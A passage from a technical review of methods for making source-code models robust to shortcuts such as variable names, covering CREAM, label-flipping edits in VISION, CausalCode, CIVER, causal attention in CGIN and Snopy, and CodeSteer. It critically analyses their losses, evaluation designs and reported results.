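Of the two extra losses, L_f matters more for robustness. It trains the network to predict each training program's label with the names removed, which is close to ordinary data augmentation. Removing L_f lowers classification accuracy to 89.90%, almost six points below ordinary CodeBERT. Gao and colleagues say this is because the model can't fully capture the naming bias without L_f. A simpler explanation is that the network then gets little training on nameless code, although its score for such code still counts fully towards the answer.

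The names-only loss L_t seems to have the opposite effect. It lowers the score on renamed code in five of six comparisons. Removing it from full CREAM raises the scores in function naming and classification, and slightly lowers the score in defect detection. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether training includes L_t, and all three scores on renamed code are lower with it. On original code, L_t raises the score in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

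A loss that helps on original code and hurts on renamed code seems to teach the model to use a shortcut. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the effect is plausible. L_t trains the network to predict labels from names, and the same parameters then process the whole program, so the loss meant to measure the shortcut may also strengthen it.

Earlier work on images guarded against this. Niu and colleagues describe a separate network for each score. In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) let two parts of their model share the component that reads the question, but kept the question-only loss from updating that component so that it would not learn the bias directly. CREAM shares everything to keep the model small, and L_t updates all of it.

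### Are the two effects really separate?

Separate networks would not fully solve the problem, since Z_k comes from an input that includes the names. A two-class calculation shows how much of the names' influence can remain. Suppose that the classes are equally common, that names and the rest of the code provide independent evidence within each class, and that training is perfect. Let t be the evidence from the names and f the evidence from the rest of the code, both in log-odds.

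The losses L_t and L_f then make Z_t equal to t and Z_f equal to f. The loss L_r makes the average of the three scores equal to the total evidence, f + t. This fixes the remaining score:

Z_k = 3(f + t) − f − t = 2f + 2t.

Putting these values into CREAM's final score and dividing by three gives

f + (1 − α/3)t.

Even full subtraction (α = 1) removes only a third of the names' contribution. In the invented numbers for `av_fft_init`, the code contributed +1 and the misleading names −2.2, for a probability of 0.23. Full subtraction would shrink the names' contribution to −1.47, giving a total of −0.47 and a probability of 0.39, so the detector would still classify the function as harmless.

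Names and code don't interact in this calculation, so a method that removed the direct effect of names and kept only their combination with the code should have removed everything. Real networks won't match these assumptions exactly, but L_r depends only on the average and doesn't keep a direct association with names out of Z_k. CREAM's labels for the scores describe what each input contains, but don't guarantee that Z_k reflects only useful combinations of names and code.

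### Choosing α

As α goes from 0 to 1, scores on renamed code rise steadily, while scores on original code peak at around α = 0.6 and then fall clearly. The subtraction removes good evidence along with bad. For example, when `arr` correctly suggests "sort", a higher α discounts that too. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) describes the same limitation in a related technique for models that read images and text. That technique corrects a model's scores by contrasting them with those of a weaker "amateur" model, which cancels out any useful signal the two share. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) applies the same kind of subtraction to toxic-language detection, but tries to keep the effect that biased words have through their context.

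At moderate values of α, the subtraction changed CodeBERT's scores on original code by less than 0.2 points in either direction in the three tasks above. Users can also change α without retraining, so someone who expects deliberately misleading names could set it to 1 and accept lower scores on ordinary code.

For each dataset, Gao and colleagues tried five values of α between 0.4 and 0.8 and chose the most robust one that did not sacrifice too much performance on the original code. They mention renamed test sets but no renamed validation data, so they may have chosen α on the same programs they used to report results. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that tuning on the shifted test set was common on VQA-CP and showed that it can greatly inflate accuracy there. A real user would not know in advance how names will differ in new code.

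The published scores are also the best of three runs, for both the ordinary networks and CREAM. But only CREAM had an α to tune, so it had more chances of a lucky result. This matters most for the claim that CREAM also improves accuracy on original code, where CodeBERT's gain of 0.58 points in defect detection comes to 16 of 2,732 functions. Selecting the best result is unlikely to explain gains as large as TBCNN's 14.6 points on renamed code.

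*CARBON* does not compare CREAM with training on randomly renamed programs. Gao and colleagues object that augmentation depends on the number and quality of the generated samples, but CREAM's network has to process three inputs for every program during both training and prediction, while a network trained on renamed copies needs only one pass to make a prediction. A later causal method, in *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025), puts the interventions into the training data instead.

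## Does training on altered programs make models ignore shortcuts?

Altering the training programs can stop a network from learning shortcut associations, whereas subtracting the influence of names at prediction time leaves the learned associations in place. One method changes the suspected shortcut and keeps the label. Another changes the program's logic just enough to reverse the label, which produces a counterfactual program.

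### Two edits to the same function

This C function returns one item of an array, or −1 if the index `i` lies outside it.

```c
int read_item(int *buf, int n, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= n)
        return -1;
    return buf[i];
}
```

A label-preserving edit renames the variables:

```c
int read_item(int *ctx, int len, int pos) {
    if (pos < 0 || pos >= len)
        return -1;
    return ctx[pos];
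}
```

A label-flipping edit deletes half of the check:

```c
int read_item(int *buf, int n, int i) {
    if (i >= n)
        return -1;
    return buf[i];
}
```

The last version still rejects indexes that are too high, but a negative index makes it read memory in front of the array.

Training on copies with renamed variables, as in ordinary augmentation, weakens any link between the name `buf` and the label but does not affect other shortcuts. The label-flipping edit puts the same names, calls and layout in both classes, so a model can tell the two versions apart only by what changed between them.

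In the invented example with projects A and B, 550 of the 1,000 functions with `ctx` were vulnerable. Suppose someone adds a copy of each of the 2,000 functions, edited to flip its label but with the names unchanged. The 550 vulnerable functions with `ctx` gain harmless copies and the other 450 gain vulnerable ones, so half of the functions with `ctx` are now vulnerable. The same is true of the functions without `ctx`, and of functions with any other feature that the edits don't change, including features that nobody suspected.

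However, the edits introduce a new shortcut. Of the 2,000 originals, 700 (35%) were vulnerable, so 1,300 of the edited copies (65%) are vulnerable. A model that called every edited function vulnerable and every original harmless would be right 65% of the time. In general, if a share π of the originals is vulnerable, a model can reach an accuracy of max(π, 1 − π) just by recognising edits, and this accuracy rises as the original data become more unbalanced.

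### Label-preserving edits with an invariance penalty

*A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* introduces CausalCode, a method that adds "intervention examples" to the training data to disrupt spurious correlations. The method also adds a regularisation term to the loss to favour internal representations that depend on causal features and stay the same when spurious ones change.

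In its simplest form, such a regulariser compares a program x with an altered version x̃ that has the same label y:

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x̃), y) + λ‖R(x) − R(x̃)‖².

Here R is the network's internal vector for a program, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first two terms are ordinary augmentation. The third, the penalty, can help when a network trained on copies with random strings still relies on `ctx` in the originals. The vector for an original then contains evidence from `ctx` that the copy's vector lacks, so the penalty raises the loss. In CodeFort, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar penalty, called logit pairing, to the model's outputs, and it added little to plain augmentation.

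An intervention only has to set the feature independently of the label, so it doesn't need to search for the most damaging rewrite, as adversarial training does. But it may never produce the rare combination of names that an attacker would find.

The experiments with CausalCode cover more tasks than those with CausalVul or CREAM. They use CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to detect defects, classify programs by what they do, translate between programming languages and repair code. The paper reports that CausalCode made both models more robust than the best existing methods did.

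A gain in robustness does not show whether a model has also become less responsive to the program's logic. The penalty alone is lowest when the network gives every program the same vector, and only the first two terms of the loss counteract this. In translation, full invariance would be a mistake, because the translated program normally has to keep the original's names.

### Label-flipping edits written by a language model

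Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, trained a detector on label-flipping edits. They selected the PrimeVul functions in CWE-20 (improper input validation). One function, `validGlxScreen`, rejects screen numbers that are too high but accepts negative ones, much like the edited `read_item`. They gave GPT-4o-mini each function's code, label and type of flaw, and asked it to reverse the label by changing the code as little as possible.

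After discarding faulty examples, Egea and colleagues had 13,778 original functions, of which 429 were vulnerable, and one edited version of each original. They turned the functions into code property graphs and trained a graph neural network based on Devign. The training sets ranged from only originals to only edited versions, and the researchers repeated examples where necessary to have equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless ones. They used a single test set, which contained both versions of functions that were absent from training.

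Compared with training on originals alone, training on a set with 60% originals raised accuracy from 51.8% to 97.8%. Training on a set with 50% originals raised the share of pairs with both versions classified correctly from 4.5% to 95.8%. It also raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of functions where the model did worst, from 0.7% to 85.5%.

When trained only on the original programs, the network found just 3.6% of the vulnerable test functions and classified nearly every function as harmless. Its training data included only about 340 different vulnerable functions, all written by programmers, whereas about 97% of the vulnerable functions in the test were GPT-4o-mini's edits. Some of the improvement must come from training on the kind of code in the test.

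### Did the network learn to recognise edits?

The same language model produced the edits in VISION's training and test sets. Almost all the original functions in the test set were harmless, so 13,349 of its 13,778 vulnerable examples are edits. A rule that labeled every edited function vulnerable and every original harmless would be right 96.9% of the time without checking for input validation.

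The rule would get both versions wrong in the 3.1% of pairs where the original was vulnerable. The table compares the rule's results with the network's, in percent.

| Originals in the training set | Accuracy | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called harmless | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 97.8 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 96.0 | 95.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
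| 0% | 79.9 | 41.5 | 57.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "Edited means vulnerable" (calculated) | 96.9 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

With 50% originals, the network behaves almost exactly like the rule. It gets both versions wrong in about 52 of roughly 1,378 test pairs (3.8%), and the rule would do so in about 43 (3.1%). With every other training set, the network made this error in at most 0.9% of pairs. The shortcut probably worked best on the 50% training set, because the full data are already half originals and half vulnerable examples. No examples had to be repeated, and nearly all the vulnerable ones would have been edits.

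The network trained with 60% originals never got both versions wrong, so it did not follow this rule. It may have learned to recognise missing checks. But its results would also fit a model that flagged every edit and had learned to flag vulnerable originals and a few harmless originals too. The test set should contain about 43 harmless edits, and the accuracy on those would distinguish the two explanations, but Egea and colleagues don't report it. The published accuracy for this network is slightly higher than the 96.8% implied by its pair results.

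Training only on edited functions makes the shortcut useless. With this training, the share of pairs in which the network classified both versions correctly fell to 41.5%, because it also flagged more than half of the unedited functions. A network that had learned to recognize the flaw itself should have done better. However, this training set had only about 340 different harmless functions, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from.

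Worst-group accuracy is unlikely to reveal the problem. Egea and colleagues form the groups by clustering the network's internal vectors and splitting each cluster by label, and they ignore any group with less than 1% of the data. Harmless edits make up about 1.6% of the data and harmless originals about 48%. Unless a cluster isolates the edits, they will be in a group with far more originals.

The printed examples suggest how a network could recognise an edit. In one, GPT-4o-mini gave the function `net_get_rate` a new parameter called `user_input`. The edited code also contains a comment saying that it introduces a vulnerability, which programmers rarely write. The conversion to a graph may discard the comment, but the new parameter remains.

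Egea and colleagues also used an explanation method to see which parts of a function influenced predictions. For one vulnerable function, the network trained on originals relied heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code. With 50% originals in training, the array and the unchecked index mattered more. That fits their claim that the network had learned the flaw, but the edit is in the same place, so a network that had learned GPT-4o-mini's style would also rely on that code. Across all functions, the average attributions for the two classes differed more with 50% originals than with originals alone (0.0016 compared with 0.0006). With 60% originals, which gave the highest accuracy, the difference was only 0.0001.

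Other models have had much more trouble with pairs of real flaws and real repairs, including Bian and colleagues' CFVul network and the much larger models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. These comparisons with VISION are not controlled, because the measures and types of flaw differ. Still, VISION's old graph network is unlikely to do so much better than these models on real repairs, and this would be easy to test.

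### How reliable are the new labels?

When an edit is meant to flip a function's label, someone has to check that the new label is correct. Egea and colleagues started with 14,944 functions and removed 1,166 whose edits were faulty or could not be validated, but they don't describe how they checked the rest. They acknowledge that some edits may be unrealistic or noisy and propose formal verification as future work.

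The edit to `net_get_rate` shows why checking is difficult. The original passes a null pointer and a length of zero to another function, `net_cmd`. The edited version passes the address of `user_input` and its correct size. Whether this is dangerous depends on what `net_cmd` does with the number and who can choose it, and neither is visible in `net_get_rate`. Risse and colleagues' reviewers had the same difficulty with real vulnerabilities.

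If GPT-4o-mini sometimes adds an unchecked input that is harmless, a network trained on these labels learns to predict what GPT-4o-mini treats as a vulnerability, and it will score well for doing so on a test with labels from the same source. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) also used language models, both to write new vulnerable functions and to rewrite existing ones without removing the flaw. The additional data improved the classifiers even though the label quality "proved questionable", so higher scores after training don't prove that the labels are right.

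Label-preserving edits are easier to verify than edits that change the label. A compiler or test suite can usually catch a faulty renaming, but a program with a missing check still compiles and passes most tests.

### Small changes to a programming problem

For models that write code, the problem description can be edited instead. In *Success is in the Details*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in programming problems so that the correct solution became very different. In one problem, the task is to maximize the product of some numbers by adding one to any of them, and the best choice is the smallest number. If "add one" becomes "double", the choice no longer matters, because the product doubles in every case.

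The researchers started from easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench and had three language models write variants. They kept only variants within a normalised edit distance of 0.13 of the original text. Four programmers with medals from an international contest then judged whether each variant was solvable, needed a different solution or had changed in difficulty. Two of them judged each variant independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. The programmers also wrote the new solutions, and running these on the original test inputs gave the new correct outputs. The resulting benchmark has 186 problems, with far better labels than VISION's.

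Most of the language models did worse on the changed problems, often by more than 15%. Their most frequent mistake was to solve the original problem instead of the changed one. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did better, in that their scores dropped less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the changed problems than on the originals. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Models also sometimes noticed the change but failed on an unusual variant, so the drop has more than one cause.

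Luo and colleagues then used such variants for training. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 102,000 variants based on Evol-Instruct, a collection of 110,000 programming exercises, and added the 30,000 most diverse ones to the original exercises. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small model by current standards, solved after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Original problems | Changed problems | Difference |
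|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 76.3 | 59.9 | 16.4 |
| With randomly chosen variants | 76.4 | 60.2 | 16.2 |
| With the most diverse variants | 79.5 | 60.8 | 18.7 |

Training on the selected variants raised the model's score by 3.2 points on the original problems but only 0.9 points on the changed ones, fewer than two of the 186, so the gap between the sets grew. Luo and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that training on variants makes models more sensitive to details, but the figures suggest that it made the model better at programming in general. Randomly chosen variants had almost no effect, so the diversity of the added exercises probably mattered more than their being small changes to existing ones.

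The training variants may also have been too similar to their originals to teach the models much about details. In half of the training pairs, the vectors of the two solutions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. For the benchmark, the researchers instead picked variants whose solutions differed as much as possible.

### Invariance and sensitivity have to be measured together

A test needs both edits that should change a model's answer, such as removing a check, and edits that shouldn't, such as renaming a variable. A model that gives every program the same answer would pass a test that only renames variables, and a model that changes its answer after every edit would pass one that only removes checks.

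Let I be the share of label-preserving edits after which the prediction stays the same, and S the share of label-flipping edits after which it changes. For the constant predictor, I is 1 and S is 0. More generally, a model that changes its answer after a share q of edits, whatever their kind, has I = 1 − q and S = q. The quantity

I + S − 1

is zero for all such models and reaches 1 only if the model responds to every label-flipping edit and to no others. The changes must also go in the right direction, so the accuracy on each version still matters.

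This measure would also reveal a shortcut like the one suspected in VISION. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rewrote harmless functions without adding a flaw. A model that flagged every edited function would change its answer for all of these rewrites, so I = 0. It would also change its answer for every label-flipping edit, so S = 1. The total would be zero, as it would be for a constant predictor.

Training on label-preserving changes can make models more stable, as He and colleagues found. But a stable model can still have very little sensitivity to changes that should alter its prediction. The models that Huang and colleagues trained with explanations withstood renaming and inserted code, yet could barely distinguish flawed code from the repaired version.

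Song, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *CIVER*, train on both kinds of edit at once. Their task is to decide whether a finding in a code review, such as "this function lacks a null check", is true. GPT-5.6 writes the reviews, and a much smaller network with about nine million trainable parameters gives each finding c a score s(x, c) for the program x. Three of the losses depend on edits:

- For a repair x_r that removes the claimed defect, the loss is max(0, m + s(x_r, c) − s(x, c)), so the score has to fall by at least a margin m.
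- For an unrelated edit x_u that leaves the defect in place, the loss is |s(x_u, c) − s(x, c)|.
- For an equivalent program x_e, with renamed variables or shifted lines, the loss is |s(x_e, c) − s(x, c)|.

With a margin of 1, a constant score incurs no penalty on the unrelated edit or the equivalent program, but a penalty of 1 on the repair. A score that drops from 2 to 0 after every edit incurs no penalty on the repair, but a penalty of 2 on each of the others. Only a score that responds to the repair alone avoids all three penalties. Song and colleagues point out that VISION lacks the control that the unrelated edits provide.

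One baseline for CIVER is a constant predictor that always answers "no". On a set of review comments that people had rated for quality, it had an accuracy of 83%, compared with 76% for CIVER, but its F1 score was zero and CIVER's was 0.43. A model can evidently be perfectly consistent without judging very well. In another test, CIVER's verdicts stayed the same in 100% of cases after renaming and line shifts, but its AUROC was only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

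On pairs of defective and repaired programs, CIVER scored the defective version higher in 88% of cases. A plain classifier trained only on whether findings were true reached 85%, so CIVER's three extra losses can't account for most of its performance. When Song and colleagues removed the losses one at a time, removing the penalty for unrelated edits lowered the share from 84% to 71%. But the paper reports the same 71%, the same AUROC and the same mean change in score for a model trained on the repair loss alone. These should be different models, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong, which weakens the drop as evidence for the penalty. The small lead over the plain classifier is a safer estimate of what the edits contributed.

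## Does causal attention separate program logic from artifacts?

Renaming variables or averaging over library calls only helps against shortcuts that someone has thought of. Causal attention is meant to learn which parts of a program are causes and which are artifacts. A network gives each part a weight between 0 and 1, and training should produce high weights for the parts that make the label true and low weights for artifacts.

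In the "causal mask" of language models, "causal" refers only to the order of the tokens. A model that writes one token at a time uses this mask during training to hide later tokens, so that it can't see the token it has to predict. The mask does not stop the model from learning shortcuts.

### From photographs to graphs

Ordinary attention learns whatever weights lower the prediction error, so it can learn a shortcut. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with animal pictures, using a training set in which most birds stand on the ground. Adding a standard attention module improved accuracy on pictures like those in the training set but lowered it when animals appeared in unusual surroundings.

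Their remedy uses two complementary attention maps, so a region weighted 0.8 in one is weighted 0.2 in the other. The first must support predictions that hold across several subsets of the training pictures. The second captures the background, which the method uses to form new subsets that differ more in background. Earlier methods relied on people to label the subsets, which is expensive and can remove useful features. For example, if every bird in the "sky" subset has its wings spread, a model that discards whatever is peculiar to that subset also discards the wings.

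Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, developed the version that researchers later applied to code. A small network gives each node of a graph a weight for the "causal" part, and the "trivial" part gets 1 minus that weight. Edges receive weights in the same way. The network then summarises the two weighted graphs as vectors h_c and h_t, and training minimises

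L = L_sup + λ₁L_unif + λ₂L_caus.

- L_sup is the cross-entropy of the label predicted from h_c.
- L_unif measures how far the prediction from h_t is from giving every class the same probability. With two classes, it is 0 for a prediction of 50% and 0.51 for a prediction of 90%.
- L_caus is the cross-entropy of the label predicted from h_c + h_t′, where h_t′ is the trivial part of another graph chosen at random. This imitates the backdoor formula by averaging over trivial parts.

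Sui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 artificial graphs. Each contains a motif that determines its class, such as a "house", and a background, such as a tree. In one training set, 90% of the houses had a tree background, compared with 10% of the other motifs. In the test set, motif and background were unrelated. A standard graph network reached 90.9% accuracy after training on unbiased data and 86.0% after training on the biased set. With causal attention, accuracy was 95.1% and 93.3%.

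When the researchers reversed the bias, so that only 10% of the houses had trees, the same network lost 6.0 points without causal attention and 5.7 with it. Causal attention made it more accurate but hardly more resistant to the bias. Two other networks benefited more, with losses about half as large or smaller.

### Which part does a shortcut end up in?

As Sui and colleagues acknowledge, the true causal part of a graph is usually unknown, so the network has to learn the weights from the labels. This can work in their artificial graphs because the motif completely determines the label. Once the network recognises a house motif, the tree adds no information and can go into the trivial part without reducing accuracy. In vulnerability datasets, however, many labels are wrong, and the code needed to tell whether a function is vulnerable often lies outside it. A shortcut can therefore add information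 even to a perfect analysis of the function.

In the invented example with projects A and B, using the name `ctx` lowered the average cross-entropy from 0.65 to 0.56. If `ctx` is in the causal part, L_sup and L_caus can both fall to 0.56. If it is in the trivial part, both stay at 0.65, because names from another function chosen at random don't help predict the label. L_unif can be zero in either case. With λ₂ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.83 in the first case and 0.97 in the second, so training favours putting the shortcut in the causal part.

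L_unif doesn't prevent this. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data by definition, so a trivial part that contains no information about the label can't contain a shortcut. If strictly enforced, the loss would push shortcuts into the causal part. In practice it may have little effect, because the classifier applied to the trivial part has no other training objective and can minimize this loss by always outputting 50%. Wang and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict the label from their second attention map, which makes more sense if the map is meant to capture misleading backgrounds.

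Sui and colleagues argue that the causal part won't grow to include the whole graph, because it shares more information with the label than the whole graph does. This reason can't be literally true, since a part computed from a graph contains no information that the graph lacks.

Other remedies for shortcuts require labels for the spurious features, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. Causal attention doesn't need these labels, but it then needs another way to distinguish shortcuts from causes. The subsets that Wang and colleagues use could sometimes provide one. `ctx` doesn't predict vulnerability within either of the two invented projects, so requiring predictions to hold in every project would expose it as a shortcut. The graph version has no such requirement, and even comparing subsets wouldn't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in all of them.

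### A causal graph network for vulnerability detection

Imgrund and colleagues used these three losses to train a small network, the causal graph isomorphism network (CGIN), on Big-Vul. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for CGIN, the ordinary graph network ReVeal, and the version of LineVul they trained on tokens without layout.

| Test programs | CGIN | ReVeal | LineVul, tokens only |
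|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Reformatted in four styles | 60.4–63.4 | 63.4–63.6 | 65.3 |
| Variables renamed, comments removed | 58.0 | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| Obfuscated | 59.4 | 50.5 | 60.7 |
| Obfuscated, then reformatted | 56.1 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Obfuscated, unneeded white space removed | 55.3 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| Combined prediction over rewritten versions | 61.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |

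CGIN's combined score equals its original score, so its confounding effect is almost zero. On obfuscated code it stayed well above ReVeal, which did no better than guessing. But CGIN started only 11.6 points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. It kept 9.4 of those points on obfuscated code, and only 5 to 6 when the obfuscated code was also reformatted or stripped of white space.

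Renaming variables and removing comments lowered CGIN's score by 3.5 points and ReVeal's by 1.3. If causal attention had reduced the reliance on names, one would expect CGIN's score to fall less than ReVeal's. LineVul without layout, which uses no causal method, scored higher than CGIN on every version of the test programs.

CGIN's scores also vary by three points between formatting styles, which should barely affect the graph, so small differences in its results may be noise. ReVeal's scores vary by only 0.2 points. Besides lacking causal attention, ReVeal has over three times as many parameters as CGIN and a different training schedule. Testing whether the causal losses explain CGIN's stability under obfuscation would require training the same network without them.

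CGIN's learned weights located flaws about as well as ReVeal with a separate explanation method. The top-ranked line was vulnerable in 43.65% of functions for CGIN, 43.09% for ReVeal and 26.86% for a random order. These percentages fit a test set of 181 functions, which would make CGIN's lead over ReVeal a single function.

In *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes this study, Ganz (2023) credits causal learning with reducing confounding effects by up to 50%. Uniform formatting shrank LineVul's confounding effect by about the same proportion, from −37% to −19%, so the 50% figure may have little to do with causal attention.

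### Using the repair to remove irrelevant code

*Snopy* (Cao, Sun and colleagues) combines causal attention with cleaner training data. Most of a vulnerable function is usually unrelated to the flaw, so Snopy uses the repair to decide which statements to keep. In an example from the Linux kernel, a function stores the length of a text in a one-byte field without checking that it fits. The repair adds a check on the variable `uri_len`. Snopy starts from that check and keeps the statements that influence it or use the values it tests. If a repair deletes lines, Snopy starts from the deleted lines that were already there when the flaw first appeared.

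Snopy prunes only vulnerable functions, and only during training, because pruning requires a repair and an undiscovered flaw has none. This creates a new artifact in the training data, where vulnerable examples are fragments and harmless ones are complete functions. A network that had learned only to recognise fragments should find few flaws in complete test functions. Pruning still raised the scores, so the network must have learned something more useful as well.

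The repair can also point to the wrong code. Risse and colleagues found that knock-on changes caused many wrong labels. After such a change, pruning would keep the misleading call and remove much of the other code.

Snopy's network takes a code property graph as input. Each node starts with a vector from CodeBERT, so the network can still use names. The weights and losses follow those of Sui and colleagues. The main addition is a cache of trivial parts. Without it, the network can pair a causal part only with trivial parts from the same batch of 128 programs. The cache holds trivial parts from six times as many programs, and larger caches brought no further gain.

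The table gives F1 scores in percent. The two middle rows are calculated from the percentage changes that Cao and colleagues report. SVulD is the best earlier detector in their comparison.

| Detector | Devign | Big-Vul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopy | 67.9 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| Snopy without pruning | 63.0 | 33.5 | 31.8 |
| Snopy without causal attention | 60.4 | 29.1 | 27.4 |
| SVulD | 66.3 | 37.0 | 35.3 |

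Causal attention contributed more than pruning on all three datasets, but neither alone beat SVulD. The version without causal attention lacks the weights, the extra losses and the cache, so its low scores don't show which of them matters. Removing only the cache had a smaller effect. The cache raised F1 by 5% to 21%, which suggests that pairing with varied trivial parts helps.

These gains are poor evidence that Snopy learned the causes of vulnerabilities. Cao and colleagues split each dataset at random and didn't test rewritten programs, so shortcuts could account for the gains. Snopy's accuracy on Devign was 67.3%, compared with 63.2% for the classifier Risse and colleagues trained on word counts.

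The Big-Vul figures are also inconsistent. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 7.2% of the test functions were vulnerable for Snopy but only 5.1% for SVulD, although both should have been tested on the same functions. Cao and colleagues present one correctly detected flaw, in which the faulty statement received the highest weight, to show that Snopy uses real vulnerability patterns.

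### Contrastive training with causal explanations

*Coca*, by many of the same researchers, uses causal reasoning only to explain predictions. It first trains graph-based detectors on programs rewritten in six ways, including renaming variables, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and swapping independent statements. One contrastive loss groups each program with its rewritten version, and another groups all functions with the same label.

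On 335,671 functions from five datasets, this method raised F1 scores from 0.346 to 0.381 for ReVeal, from 0.320 to 0.359 for Devign's network, and from 0.272 to 0.323 for DeepWuKong, which works on program slices. With contrastive losses that ignore the labels, all three scored lower than with ordinary training. The gain therefore depends on making the representations of functions with the same label more similar, which also brings together vulnerable functions that share a shortcut. As with Snopy, the test programs were randomly sampled and not rewritten, so these scores don't measure robustness.

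To explain why a detector flagged a function, *Coca* then searches for a small set of statements that is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. It minimises

size + αL_f + (1 − α)L_c,

where L_f is low if the chosen statements alone produce the same prediction, and L_c is low if removing them changes it. The first condition on its own tends to include redundant statements, and the second tends to miss relevant ones.

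The researchers compared the explanations with annotated statements in another dataset, D2A. They measured overlap as the number of statements common to both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 34% for ordinary ReVeal and 45% after contrastive training. With P2IM, an earlier explanation method, it rose from 29% to 36%. These increases are better evidence than the F1 scores are that training shifted predictions towards relevant code. Still, the explanations identify causes of the model's output, which need not be causes of the vulnerability. For example, if a detector relies on `ctx`, a correct explanation has to include `ctx` even if it did not cause the vulnerability.

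### Steering attention by program analysis

Program analysis can identify relevant code without any labels. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, use this to help language models read obfuscated Java programs. Their method, CodeSteer, finds the statements that depend on a program's input and also influence its output, and gives their tokens higher relevance p. While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer changes the attention A(k) to each token k to

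A(k)(pₖ + ε)^β / Σⱼ A(j)(pⱼ + ε)^β,

where β sets the strength and ε is a small constant. Suppose a relevant token has 20% of the attention and a token in dead code has 80%, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1 and a negligible ε, the relevant token's share rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69%. CodeSteer does this for roughly a quarter of the attention heads in some of the model's later layers, without any retraining.

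The models had to decide whether a statement about a program's output was true. The obfuscation renamed identifiers, inserted dead code, flattened the control flow or added indirect calls. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers on two benchmarks. All four models are small and far behind the best models of late 2026.

| Model | HumanEval-X: original | Obfuscated | Steered | CruxEval-X: original | Obfuscated | Steered |
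|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 79.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.6 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.3 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 91.6 | 81.1 | 86.2 |

Steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the loss. Naming the relevant code in the prompt instead was usually less effective, and sometimes lowered the score further. The 107% means that Qwen2.5 7B did better on obfuscated code with steering than on the original code without it. Because Rong and colleagues compare steered answers on obfuscated code with unsteered answers on original code, some of the gain may be a general improvement that steering would also bring on ordinary programs.

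Renaming accounted for most of Qwen2.5 7B's loss on HumanEval-X, lowering its score to 40.2% before steering raised it to 78.3%. Lost understanding alone doesn't easily explain the lower score, because random guessing on true-or-false questions would get about half right. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and steering may have corrected that.

In a smaller test of other transformations, steering recovered most or all of the loss from decoy branches and rewritten loops. It didn't help when the obfuscation inverted conditions or replaced arithmetic with equivalent expressions. In those cases, a relevant statement is itself hard to interpret, and more attention to it doesn't make it easier.

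Steering also changed how Qwen2.5 7B explained its answers. In a sample of correct answers to renamed programs, the share that relied on superficial cues fell from 10.7% to 2.7%, but the share with an unsupported or invented step rose from 24.0% to 28.7%, the same as for the original code. Scaling to longer programs is also difficult, since the analysis tool could slice only 152 of 820 programs with 300 to 600 lines.

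The method also requires knowing in advance which value matters. For output prediction, that is the printed result or the tested condition, but someone looking for an unknown vulnerability doesn't know which value to choose. Rong and colleagues' only security example is an obfuscated C program that copies 24 characters into a 16-character buffer. Qwen3-Coder 30B identified the memory error even without steering, but gave the input's length as 28 characters. With steering, it gave the correct length.

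## Do the gains carry over to new projects, datasets and languages?

A model that ignores variable names gives the same answer after someone renames them, but it may still fail on a new project. The new project may call different libraries, contain different kinds of bugs and have a different share of vulnerable functions. In the invented example, removing the influence of `ctx` still gave the wrong risk estimate for project C.

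*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) suggests that names explain little of the drop in performance between projects. It tests classifiers that use code metrics, tokens or both, and measures them by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of functions that are vulnerable. The classifiers scored about 0.64 on a random split, but 0.42 to 0.44 when trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. Renaming the identifiers raised the cross-project scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifier that used only code metrics gained the most, so even this small gain may not come from removing misleading names.

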